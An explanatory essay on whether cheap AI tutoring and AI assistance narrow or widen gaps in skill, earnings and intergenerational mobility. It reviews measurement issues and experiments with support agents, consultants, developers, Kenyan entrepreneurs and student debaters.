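# Does cheap AI instruction narrow or widen gaps in skills and mobility?

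## What would count as narrowing or widening

An AI tutor is a program that explains a subject, sets questions and corrects answers in conversation with a learner. Most run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and once a company has built a tutor, each extra lesson costs almost nothing. Human tutors are expensive, so individual teaching has mostly gone to children whose parents could pay for it. Cheap instruction might narrow the gaps between poorer and richer children in skills and, decades later, in earnings. It might also widen them if children who already do well get more out of it.

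The evidence so far is mixed. In many workplace experiments, AI help improves the weakest performers' results most, but earlier education technology often helped advantaged learners most. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, also reports workplace trials in which performance gaps persisted or widened, especially where the task was ambiguous or required judgment. Some of this conflict is real, but some arises because people use "gap" to mean at least four different things.

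### Four gaps

The workplace experiments mostly measure assisted performance, meaning how well someone does a task while using AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave adults with more and less schooling the same business problem. AI closed about 75% of the productivity gap between the groups, according to Lichtinger's summary in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*.

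Retained skill is how well someone who used AI later performs without it. It may be unrelated to assisted performance, since a person can hand in a good answer that the AI wrote. Cruces and colleagues found that heavy use of AI predicted strong work on the task even among people who barely engaged with it, but in the follow-up only those who combined heavy use with high engagement did substantially better.

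A smaller gap between strong and weak performers on one task is weak evidence about the spread of earnings. Lichtinger points out that the experiments give everyone the same task, whereas in the economy people in different occupations do different tasks, as do juniors and seniors in the same occupation. An experiment that gives workers a tool also can't capture an employer's decision to do without the worker.

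The last of the four is the link between parents' and children's incomes. If cleaners' wages rose towards lawyers' wages, but every cleaner's child still became a cleaner and every lawyer's child a lawyer, the earnings gap would narrow but the link would stay as tight as before. Equal skill would not necessarily loosen it either. *Social Mobility in Western Countries* (Nybom, Rodríguez Mora and Salvanes, 2026) reviews reasons why employers may pay the children of the rich more than equally skilled children of the poor, such as family networks and discrimination.

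### Measures of mobility

Economists use "mobility" to mean two things, which can move in opposite directions. Relative mobility is higher when children's income rank depends less on their parents' rank. It would be high if children from the poorest and richest tenths of families ended up, on average, at the 45th and 55th percentiles of their own generation, and low if they ended up at the 20th and 80th. Absolute mobility is the share of children who earn more than their parents did.

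The rank-rank slope is the most stable relative measure of mobility. Researchers rank parents by income from 1 to 100, rank their children the same way, and estimate how much a child's rank rises with each one-place rise in the parents' rank. In *Where Is the Land of Opportunity?*, Chetty, Hendren and colleagues (2014) estimated a slope of 0.34 from American tax records, which means that children whose parents rank 10 percentiles higher rank 3.4 percentiles higher on average. One child can rise in rank only if another falls, so a tutor that raised every child's skill and pay in proportion would not change the slope. A fall in the slope can also be unwelcome, because it can happen when the children of the rich do worse and nobody else does better.

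The older measure is the intergenerational elasticity, or IGE, the percentage difference in children's income that goes with a one percent difference in parents' income. With an IGE of 0.4, two families whose incomes differ by 10% have children whose incomes differ by about 4%. The usual formula is

IGE = correlation of (log) incomes × (spread of children's log incomes ÷ spread of parents' log incomes).

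The second factor makes the IGE depend on how inequality changes between generations. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal spreads, the IGE is 0.5. If the children's incomes are 20% more spread out than their parents' were, it rises to 0.6, even though the children's ranks haven't changed. Brookings' *Measuring relative mobility, part 1* illustrates the reverse with an invented society that has two types of job. All children take the same type of job as their parents, but the pay gap between the types narrows from one generation to the next. The IGE drops from 1.06 to 0.42, which looks like a huge gain in mobility, while the rank-rank slope stays at 0.73.

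The IGE is also hard to estimate. Chetty and colleagues' estimates ranged from 0.26 to 0.70 on the same tax data, depending on choices such as how to treat children with no income. Most data sets cover only a few years of each working life, and *A Lifecycle Estimator of Intergenerational Income Mobility* (Mello, Nybom and Stuhler, 2025) shows that children of affluent families have faster income growth, so a few years of data can miss part of their advantage. *Identification and Estimation of Intergenerational Income Mobility Measures* (Puerta-Cuartas, 2026) statistically reconstructs whole careers and puts the American IGE between 0.6 and 0.7, with an average of 0.64, while the conventional method gives 0.43 on the same survey. Economists also disagree about the trend. Mello and colleagues find mobility largely stable in the United States and Sweden despite rising inequality, while *Approaches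 to Measuring Economic Mobility* (Mazumder, 2020) finds that the American IGE has risen since 1980. The effect of a tutoring program on the IGE could be hard to distinguish from these differences between estimates.

The trend in absolute mobility is clearer, at least in the United States. In *The fading American dream*, Chetty, Grusky and colleagues (2017) estimate that 92% of children born in 1940 earned more than their parents, against 50% of those born in 1984. They also simulated two alternatives for the 1980 cohort. Restoring the faster economic growth of the earlier period, with income distributed as it is now, raised the rate only to 62%, while keeping actual growth but distributing it as it was for the 1940 cohort raised the rate to 80%. Absolute mobility therefore depends heavily on growth and on who receives it, and AI could change both in ways unrelated to instruction.

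### Measures of a gain in skill

Test scores come in arbitrary units, so researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are within a group. If pupils with a tutor average 63, pupils without one average 60, and the SD is 15, the effect is 0.20 SD.

Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, collected 1,942 effects from 747 randomized trials and found a median of 0.10 standard deviations (SD). He proposes calling effects of 0.20 SD or more large, and notes that by fifth grade pupils improve by about 0.40 SD or less over a school year. Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, find the same median in trials from low- and middle-income countries, but caution that the size of an SD varies across populations and tests. This matters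 when comparing weak and strong pupils. One tutoring program in Chicago high schools raised math scores by 0.23 SD when the evaluators used the spread of scores among comparable pupils, and by 0.19 SD when they used the wider national spread.

Trials also differ in whose scores they average. The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being offered or assigned a program, including on people who never use it. If 40 pupils in 100 accept an offer of tutoring and gain 0.20 SD each, and the rest gain nothing, the intent-to-treat effect is 0.08 SD. For the Chicago program, Kraft reports an effect of 0.23 SD for receiving tutoring and 0.13 SD for being offered it, with 41% of pupils taking it up. Those three figures cannot all come from one calculation, since 41% of 0.23 is about 0.09. The effect of the offer is usually more useful for questions about inequality, because it reflects differences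 between groups in who takes part.

An average effect, however large, does not reveal whether a gap has changed. Universal free school breakfasts raised math scores by 0.09 SD, which equals 11% of the gap between Black and white American pupils, and it is tempting to read this as 11% of the gap closed. Kraft warns against that reading: if both groups gain 0.09 SD, the gap has not moved. What matters is the interaction effect, meaning how the effect changes with baseline achievement, a learner's score before the program began. In a simple version,

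effect = b + d × baseline,

with baseline in SDs above or below the average. Take b = 0.10 and d = −0.05. A pupil who starts one SD below average then gains 0.15 SD, a pupil who starts one SD above gains 0.05, and the distance between them shrinks by 0.10. A positive d would widen it. Trials need far more participants to estimate d than to estimate b, so a report that a program worked equally well for everyone often means only that the trial was too small to tell.

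### Points, percentages and low ceilings

Even with perfect data, whether a gap narrows or widens can depend on the unit. Suppose a weak pupil's test score rises from 20 to 30 and a strong pupil's from 60 to 75. The gap narrows in relative terms, because the weak pupil improves by 50% and the strong pupil by 25%, so the strong pupil's score falls from 3 times the weak pupil's to 2.5 times. But the gap in points widens from 40 to 45. Either measure can be sensible for output that an employer sells, such as calls answered. For test scores, percentages mean very little because the zero point is an arbitrary choice by the test's designers.

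Gaps measured in points also depend on the test's scale. A test ranks pupils, but the step from 20 to 30 may not represent the same amount of learning as the step from 60 to 70. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, rescaled the scores in two American surveys without changing the order of the pupils. In one survey, a plausible rescaling turned a growing gap into a shrinking one. von Hippel and Hamrock (2019) likewise conclude that measurement artifacts have distorted many findings about how gaps grow. Comparisons that use order alone, such as the share of poorer pupils who score above the typical richer pupil, do not have this problem.

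The artifact most likely to matter for AI tutors is a low test ceiling, which can make a gap appear to narrow when it hasn't. Evidence Based Education (2025) describes a pupil who scores 45 out of 50 in the autumn and 48 at the end of the year. The pupil may have learned a little, or may have learned a lot and run out of hard questions. Suppose a pupil who starts at 45 and a classmate who starts at 25 both learn 10 points' worth. The classmate scores 35, but the stronger pupil scores 50 because the test can't record 55. The measured gap falls from 20 points to 15, although the true gap is still 20. A gap may also truly narrow in an unwelcome way, as when strong pupils lose more than weak ones, which is called levelling down. Telling these cases apart requires each group's scores before and after, on a test hard enough that the strongest pupils don't reach the maximum.

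### An accounting of who gains

A group's average gain in skill from a free tutor can be broken into four quantities:

average gain = u × h × r − c.

Here u is take-up, the share of people offered the tool who use it; h is the hours each user puts in; r is the return, the skill gained per hour of use; and c is the skill lost through outsourcing, which means letting AI do the work that was meant to produce the learning. Because c is an average over the whole group, it includes pupils who never open the tutor but give their homework to a chatbot. The left-hand side is the intent-to-treat effect on retained skill. The gap between two groups widens if this effect is larger for the advantaged group.

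Equal access does not make the totals equal. Suppose a school system gives the same tutor to every pupil, and the two groups use it as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| | Advantaged pupils | Disadvantaged pupils |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take-up (u) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hours per user (h) | 30 | 20 |
| Return per hour (r), in SD | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Loss through outsourcing (c), in SD | 0.010 | 0.020 |
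| Average gain, in SD | 0.134 | 0.060 |

Disadvantaged pupils learn more from each hour with the tutor, so a study that measured gains per hour of use would find that it helps them more. The gap still widens by 0.074 SD, because advantaged pupils average 18 hours with the tutor (60% take-up × 30 hours) and disadvantaged pupils average 8. To keep the gap from growing at 8 hours, disadvantaged pupils would have to gain about 0.019 SD per hour, well over twice what advantaged pupils gain. If the school got both groups to the same take-up and 30 hours of use, disadvantaged pupils would gain 0.160 SD and the gap would narrow slightly.

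Kraft cites an estimate that a 0.20 SD gain in achievement raises lifetime earnings by about 2%. At that rate, the widening in the example is worth roughly 0.7% of lifetime earnings.

The formula is a simplification. The return per hour, r, probably falls as hours increase, and the pupils who take up an offer may be those with the most to gain from it. The return also depends on what the hour replaces. An hour with an AI tutor adds more for a child who would otherwise have had no help than for one who would have spent it with a human tutor, which is one reason to expect r to be higher in poorer families.

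### Low scores and low income

"Disadvantaged" in the table could mean pupils with low baseline achievement or pupils from low-income families. The two groups overlap, but many children belong to only one. Most trials sort people only by baseline achievement. The workplace experiments that Lichtinger reviews compare people by skill, experience or education, not by their parents' income.

The same tutor can narrow the gap between low and high scorers while widening the gap by family income. Suppose there are 50 children from poorer families, 30 of them low scorers, and 50 from richer families, 20 of them low scorers. The tutor helps only low scorers, but those from richer families use it twice as much, so they gain 0.16 SD and those from poorer families gain 0.08. Low scorers gain 0.112 SD on average and high scorers gain nothing, so a trial that recorded baseline scores but not family income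 would show a clear narrowing. But averaged over all the children in each income group, the richer children gain 0.064 SD and the poorer ones 0.048, so the gap by family income widens.

The skill gap relevant to mobility is the one between children from richer and poorer families. Nybom and colleagues find that high-income countries have more income mobility where children from poorer homes score closer to their classmates in primary school math. This is a correlation between countries that differ in many other ways, so it does not show that closing the math gap would raise mobility. Still, a trial cannot show whether that gap changed without data on parents' incomes.

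## Why weaker workers gain most when AI helps with a set task

The evidence that AI helps weak performers most comes mainly from studies of adults at work. The best-known experiments ran between 2020 and 2023, using models far less capable than those in use in late 2026.

### Four experiments

In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave many of them an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, which agents could use, edit or ignore. Access was not random, but trainers could take only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team started in different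 months. The researchers could therefore compare each agent's change in output with that of colleagues still waiting for access.

On average, the assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15%, from about 2.0 to 2.3. Agents in the bottom fifth for skill, judged by their earlier speed, resolution rate and customer ratings, gained 36%. Agents in the top fifth showed no significant gain, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. Experience mattered separately from skill. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 resolutions an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained none. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour within two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months.

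These results could partly reflect luck, since an agent who looks weak after a bad few months will tend to recover with or without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by plotting the output of the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of agents. Output rose in all three groups after agents got the AI assistant, including the strongest third, whose output would have fallen if luck explained the pattern.

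Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran a randomized experiment in early 2023. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals online and paid each of them to do two writing tasks, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half received instructions for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it on the second task. That half finished the second task 11 minutes sooner than the control group, which took 27 minutes on average. Professionals who did not know who had used AI graded that half's work 0.45 standard deviations higher.

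In the ChatGPT group, people with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on a seven-point scale, while people with high grades stayed where they were. Both low and high scorers saved about 10 minutes. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the ChatGPT group, which Noy and Zhang describe as erasing more than half of the initial inequality. But the correlation measures how far good writers stayed ahead, and it can fall without the grades becoming any less spread out. The larger gain among low scorers is better evidence that the grades moved closer together, and the control group rules out luck on the first task as the explanation.

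The consultant experiment is harder to interpret. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half of them developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 short tasks, including brainstorming, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Each worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short guide to writing prompts. The figures people usually quote come from the 2023 working paper. As Lichtinger reports them, quality rose by about 43% for consultants in the bottom half on an earlier task and by 17% for those in the top half. The published version reports only that the bottom half gained more.

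That comparison probably exaggerates the compression, because it compares AI users' scores on an earlier task, done without AI, with their later scores using AI, and leaves out the control group. Suppose two consultants would normally score 5, but on the first task one has a bad day and scores 4 while the other has a good day and scores 6. If AI then adds one point to each consultant's normal score, both get 6 on the second task. The "weak" consultant appears to gain 50% and the "strong" one nothing, although AI helped them equally. The first task seems to have been a poor guide to lasting skill. Across the whole sample, consultants who scored a point higher on it scored only about 0.17 points higher on the second, though AI may have weakened that link.

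The overall spread of scores did not shrink either:

| Group | Mean quality (scale of 1 to 10) | SD | SD as a share of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 4.38 | 0.45 | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 5.68 | 0.61 | 11% |
| GPT-4 and prompting guide | 5.86 | 0.52 | 9% |

Scores were more spread out in points with AI than without it, but the spread relative to the mean barely changed. The weaker half can gain more while the spread stays the same if AI creates new differences between people, for example in how well they use it.

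The other half of the consultants worked on a business case the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. Of those working without AI, 84% reached the right recommendation, compared with 71% of those given only GPT-4 and 60% of those given GPT-4 and the prompting guide.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three trials from 2022 and 2023, in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave some of their software developers, chosen at random, early access to GitHub Copilot. At the time, Copilot suggested code as developers typed. Developers who used it completed 26% more pull requests, the packages of code they submit for review. The estimate is noisy, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. At Microsoft, the only company that supplied data on seniority, newer and more junior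 developers gained more, though Cui and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Newer developers were also more likely to try the tool: 82% did, compared with 72% of the others.

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly finds the same pattern on set tasks. *AI and jobs* concludes that less-skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, and an experiment by Cruces and colleagues, which compared adults by education, fits that conclusion. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports signs that AI can disrupt the best agents' workflows. This is consistent with the slight fall in quality that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among the best agents in their study.

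At least one study, *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), is an exception. Participants taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill in getting useful answers out of the model and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or did worse. Differences of this sort could explain why the consultants' scores stayed so spread out.

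### Where the extra gain comes from

Simple averaging is enough to produce compression. Suppose a finished piece of work is a blend of what the AI would produce and what the worker would have produced alone:

assisted result = w × AI's result + (1 − w) × worker's own result,

where w is the AI's share, between 0 and 1. The worker's gain is then w × (AI's result − own result), which is largest for the weakest worker and negative for anyone better than the AI. Say the AI's draft is worth 5 points and w is 0.6. A worker who would have scored 3 now scores 4.2, and one who would have scored 6 now scores 5.4. The gap falls from 3 points to 1.2, and a third of that fall is levelling down, because the stronger worker has lost 0.6. Something like this may happen in practice. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite an experiment with law school exams in which AI helped the weakest students enormously while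 the strongest did worse.

This arithmetic doesn't require anyone to learn anything, or even to use the AI well. It doesn't explain why the AI's contribution is better than the weaker worker's own, or why workers rely on the AI as much as they do.

One reason is that the AI supplies something the novice lacks. The best evidence comes from the support agents studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. On the most common problems, such as payroll questions, the assistant shortened chats by about 10%, presumably because even new agents knew the answers. It shortened them by 14% on moderately rare problems and by 11% on the rarest, where it had few examples to learn from and sometimes offered no suggestion. Among problems that were equally common overall, it saved 15% of the time on those an agent had seldom handled and 10% on those the agent handled most often. The assistant also made agents' English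 more fluent, with a larger improvement in the Philippines than in the United States. Cruces and colleagues likewise argue that their less-educated participants gained more because the AI supplied inputs they lacked.

The assistant may also have spread the best agents' habits. Its developer gave extra weight to top performers' chats in training, so weak agents received suggestions modeled on better colleagues, while top agents mostly received versions of what they already did. Consistent with this, the similarity between low- and high-skill agents' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the low-skill agents' writing changed more. That is a sizable shift, given that a single agent's chats from different months score only 0.67. But people who copy from the same source will sound more alike no matter whose habits it reflects, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence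 suggestive. The explanation also fits the other experiments less well. ChatGPT was presumably trained on plenty of good professional writing, but not on the work of the best performers among Noy and Zhang's participants.

In the writing experiment, the more likely explanation is that people could hand in the AI's output almost unchanged. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first draft unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and most for less than two. Longer editing did not lead to better grades, and the users' work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output that Noy and Zhang gave to the same graders. In the formula, w was close to 1, so a writer's own ability could barely affect the grade, which would explain why first-task grades stopped predicting second-task grades.

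The tasks suited AI because, as Noy and Zhang point out, each one fitted into a short prompt, called for fairly generic writing, and needed neither inside knowledge of a company nor precise facts. Much homework is similar, so AI should narrow the spread of homework grades, but that would not mean weaker pupils had learned more.

Support agents relied on the AI much less, following 38% of its suggestions on average. Those who followed the fewest in their first month still gained 10% in output, and those who followed the most gained close to 25%, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. The top agents followed suggestions about as often as everyone else, and more often over time, even though the quality of their chats declined. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that accepting an adequate suggestion took less effort than writing a better reply.

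Finally, some of the compression could come from a low ceiling on scores. This is plausible for Noy and Zhang's seven-point scale, because their best writers gained nothing in grades but saved as much time as the others, so AI helped them in a way the grades didn't capture. A ceiling can't explain the main results elsewhere. Resolutions per hour have no maximum, and the best support agents still did not improve. The consultants who used AI averaged less than 6 out of 10, so most of them had plenty of room to score higher.

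### When the assistant was down

If the assistant gave agents knowledge and good habits, they might have kept some of both when it was unavailable. If they were only passing on its text, their performance should have returned to its old level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could examine this because the system sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours. In September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed it with a load test, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%.

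Agents finished chats 10–15% faster with the assistant working than before they had it, and they were still 15–25% faster than before during outages. In an outage one month after getting access, agents were not much faster than before, but after three months they were. Agents who had followed many suggestions from the start improved quickly, while those who had often ignored them showed no improvement during outages, even after long use.

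This pattern looks like learning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that agents who tried a suggestion saw how the customer reacted and kept what worked. The assistant's suggestions were also better instruction than the agents' weekly coaching, because each was a specific reply offered during the conversation. Managers could review only a few chats, and often told agents only that a number was poor, for instance that they took too long.

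The size of the effect is doubtful, though, because outages were rare and the estimates are noisy. It would also be strange if agents really worked faster without the tool than with it, and the chats that fell within outages may have been easier. The test covers only speed, since the researchers could not tell which chats had ended in a solution. They also grouped agents by how closely they followed suggestions rather than by how good they had been beforehand. The outages are decent evidence that agents as a group retained some skill, but they do not show whether the gap between weak and strong agents was smaller without the assistant.

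### From one task to inequality

Everyone in these experiments did the same task, so Lichtinger objects to the common reading of them as evidence that AI will reduce economic inequality. In a law firm, for example, a first-year associate drafts memos and a partner manages clients. If researchers asked both to draft a memo, AI would probably help the associate more. But that result would be little evidence of how AI affects inequality in the firm, because the partner does not draft memos and may come to need fewer associates.

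The same problem arises between occupations. Suppose an hour of work is worth $16 from a weaker support agent and $24 from a stronger one, and $70 from a weaker consultant and $90 from a stronger one. With AI, an hour is worth $24 from either agent, and $110 and $114 from the two consultants. An experiment in either occupation would show the skill gap narrowing sharply, from $8 to nothing among agents and from $20 to $4 among consultants. But the gap between the average consultant and the average agent would grow from $60 to $88. These numbers are invented, but the experiments don't rule out something similar.

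Cui and colleagues' trials provide some evidence against the objection, because the developers were doing their normal work, with tasks suited to their seniority, and the juniors still seemed to gain more. But the trials covered one occupation, had seniority data from one company, and measured completed code. Senior staff spend less of their time writing code, so a count of pull requests would miss some of how AI helped them.

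The participants also already held the job or were qualified for it. Boston Consulting Group admits about 1% of applicants, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues note that their "lower-skill" consultants would look extremely skilled almost anywhere else. Noy and Zhang's writers had degrees, and most had done similar tasks before. Even the weakest participants could probably recognize a passable answer from the AI. A pupil lost in algebra may not be able to, so we can only guess whether struggling pupils would gain as weak consultants did.

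Most participants also didn't have to find the tool themselves. Support agents got a three-hour training session, and nearly 98% of the consultants who were given GPT-4 used it at least once, so take-up in the earlier accounting was close to 1 for weak and strong workers alike. Take-up was lower where use was more voluntary. In Cui and colleagues' trials, 30–40% of the developers never tried Copilot, although it was free to them and worked inside software they already used. Juniors were more likely to use it, but that may not hold elsewhere. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite evidence that early adopters are disproportionately male and confident with technology, and that their gains can widen existing gaps.

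Even so, AI does narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers within a set task. Lichtinger, who presses the objection hardest, calls the finding robust and well replicated. Researchers have found it with several generations of AI, in customer service, writing and programming, and with measures as different as blind grades and hourly output. The consultant study offers the weakest evidence of the four, but the general result does not depend on it.

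With the assistant, customers of the support agents also became about 25% less likely to ask for a manager, and the drop appeared to be largest for agents who had been weak or new. Among agents in their first six months, the share who quit was about 10 percentage points lower with the assistant, against a usual rate of 25%, although the company may have given access first to people it expected to stay. If AI makes beginners competent this much sooner, it could also open some occupations to people who would not otherwise qualify. Lichtinger is cautiously optimistic about this because more competition for well-paid jobs would tend to narrow pay differences.

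## When judgment decides who gains from AI advice

In most of the experiments where AI helped weak workers most, people could use its output with little change. Much work requires more judgment. A shopkeeper who asks an AI how to earn more has to choose from a list of suggestions, some of which would help that particular shop and some of which would hurt it. Researchers have run fewer experiments on tasks of this kind, but in several of them the people who were already doing better gained more.

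### Business advice in Kenya

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) describe the most informative of these experiments in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. In 2023 they recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and cybercafes. The median owner was 26, held a college degree and had run the business for a year. A random half got a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp, which they could ask anything about their business as often as they liked. It answered with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one. The other half got links to business training guides, which almost nobody uses. The guides served as a placebo, in case owners did better, or said they did, just because researchers had given them something.

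The researchers asked about revenue and profit three times beforehand and four times in the two months afterwards. On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference (0.05 SD, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, firms that had started below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the AI, while those that had started above it may have done over 15% better.

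The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. Results vary so much among the stronger firms that their gain falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. The loss and the difference between the two groups are significant at that level, even after Otis and colleagues correct for making multiple comparisons. Luck in the early surveys can't explain the split, because the researchers compared weak firms that had the AI with equally weak firms that didn't. The pattern is less clear on a scale close to percentages, although the researchers argue this scale distorts the results of firms with almost no income.

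About 88% of the weaker owners used the tool, compared with 84% of the stronger owners, and the weaker owners sent slightly more messages. The two groups also asked similar questions. Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict from an owner's messages whether the firm was weak or strong, and it was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. It did no better when given the AI's answers. Both groups got a similar mix of suggestions, typically about a dozen per owner.

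Weaker and stronger owners then acted differently. Among weaker owners without AI, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. Access to the AI raised that share by 12 percentage points. Discounts and advertising cost money immediately, and if sales don't rise, profits fall. Stronger owners with AI were more likely to describe changes specific to their firm. One began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

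It can be hard to choose which AI suggestion to follow. One of the weaker owners, a milk seller, asked what else to stock, and the AI suggested tea and coffee, cereal, bread, sweeteners or other dairy products. All five would have sounded reasonable to an outsider. The seller chose dairy, and later reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products.

The same advice can raise one owner's profit and lower another's, depending on which suggestions they follow. Suppose an owner gets five suggestions, of which one would raise profit by 20%, two would change nothing and two would cut profit by 10%. An owner who picks one at random breaks even on average. Always picking the best suggestion raises profit by 20%, while always picking a harmful one cuts it by 10%. The weaker Kenyan owners lost on average, so either they chose worse than chance or the typical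 suggestion was bad for firms like theirs.

Selection is therefore the likely cause, since the researchers looked for differences at each earlier step and found none. But the analysis of what owners did was exploratory and relied on their own descriptions. Money could matter as well as judgment, because an owner with savings can buy gaming equipment to rent out, while one without may be able to afford only a small discount. Two months is also a short time for advertising to pay off. The experiment does show that it wasn't enough to warn owners that the AI might give bad advice and tell them to think carefully about what to follow.

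### Knowing the subject and knowing the tool

Students in a spoken debate can't simply hand in the AI's text. For *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) ran a debate competition for 142 undergraduates in Spain in the spring of 2023. They debated economic policy one-on-one, on questions such as whether the state should set rents. Everyone did the first round without AI. A random half then had 20 minutes of ChatGPT training and could use it to prepare for the later rounds. Each student had three minutes to make a case and two to answer the opponent and conclude. Judges who didn't know about the experiment scored the recordings.

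The average gain from ChatGPT was 0.15 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of this size. Students in the top half after the first round scored about 5% higher with ChatGPT than without it, and those in the bottom half gained nothing. Students on merit scholarships gained about 12%, compared with less than 2% for the others. A possible reason, based on the judges' marks, is that ChatGPT made the other students' positions clearer but did not improve their evidence, rebuttals or rhetoric, whereas the scholarship students improved in all of these. The gap was especially wide for the credibility of evidence, which fits the explanation that weaker students could not tell ChatGPT's good material from its bad.

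These results support the direction of the Kenyan finding but add little evidence about the size of such differences. Only about 15% of the students held scholarships, so the scholarship comparison rests on roughly 20 people. Roldán-Monés also gives two different figures for the gain in the top half, 0.47 SD and 0.8 SD.

Experience can matter in a similar way. In data on more than 160,000 software developers, Daniotti and colleagues (2026) found that the productivity gains from AI went mainly to experienced developers, with little sign of a benefit early in a career, according to the summary in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. This conflicts with the randomized trials by Cui and colleagues, in which junior developers at one company seemed to gain more. The trials are stronger evidence on cause and effect. One possible explanation is code review. In a large company,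 colleagues usually check a junior's code before accepting it, which supplies some of the judgment that the junior lacks and that a junior working alone would have to do without.

How much a person must already know depends on the task. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, describes an experiment at IG Group, a trading company based in the UK. Bojinov and colleagues had 78 employees plan and write articles about investing for the company's website. Twelve were web analysts, whose job includes writing such articles, 26 worked in marketing, and 40 were technology specialists such as software developers. Their average grades with AI, out of 5, were:

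| Group | Planning the article | Writing it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web analysts | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 4.05 | 3.42 |

With AI, everyone could plan an article about equally well. The marketers could also write one almost as well as the analysts, but the technology specialists could not. McFowland, one of the researchers, attributes this difference to the marketers' better sense of what information to look for and how to use it. But Rand reports no grades for articles written without AI, and the technology specialists might have been even further behind without it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that there are limits to how much AI narrows gaps than that AI widens them.

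Knowledge of the subject helps people filter AI output, and so does skill in using the tool. This skill mattered in an experiment by Anand and Idan, who call it AI interaction competence. It includes writing precise prompts, refining them over several rounds and checking the answers. Their 179 participants, mostly engineering undergraduates in Texas, spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. Those who used only ChatGPT averaged 56% on the final exam, compared with 48% for those who could use anything except a language model.

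Beginners gained more from ChatGPT than advanced students did, but only if they were good at directing it. Beginners who weren't good at this gained much less, although they had just as much left to learn. Anand and Idan suggest that open-ended use is hard for people who don't know what to ask or can't tell when an explanation is incomplete. Liking the tool correlated only weakly (0.26) with skill at using it. Similarly, in Kenya, owners who had already used ChatGPT every week gained no more than the others.

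Two problems make this result less certain. Twenty people dropped out of the group without AI and nine dropped out of the group with AI, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable by the time of the exam. The paper also describes its key measure, interaction competence, inconsistently. It lists the measure among the skills participants rated themselves on, but elsewhere says the researchers inferred it from behavior. If it was a self-rating, it may partly reflect confidence.

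### How a gap can close and then reopen

Whether AI narrows or widens a gap could also depend on how good the AI is, compared with the people using it. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, set out a model of this. In its simplest version, a job consists of two equally important tasks, and

output = √(skill in task 1 × skill in task 2).

Because the skills multiply, being good at one task is worth more to someone who is also good at the other. Workers give the AI any task it does better than they do and do the rest themselves.

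Suppose the tasks are drafting options and choosing between them. A strong worker has a skill of 4 in drafting and 9 in choosing, and so produces √(4 × 9) = 6. A weak worker has 1 in drafting and 4 in choosing, and produces 2. Now add an AI that can only draft, and let it improve:

| AI's drafting skill | Weak worker's output | Strong worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
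| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 1.5 |

Until the AI can write better drafts than the strong worker, only the weak worker uses it, and the gap between them shrinks. After that, both use it, so their drafts are equally good and they differ only in how well they choose. Each further improvement in the drafts helps the better chooser more, so the gap grows again and eventually exceeds its original size.

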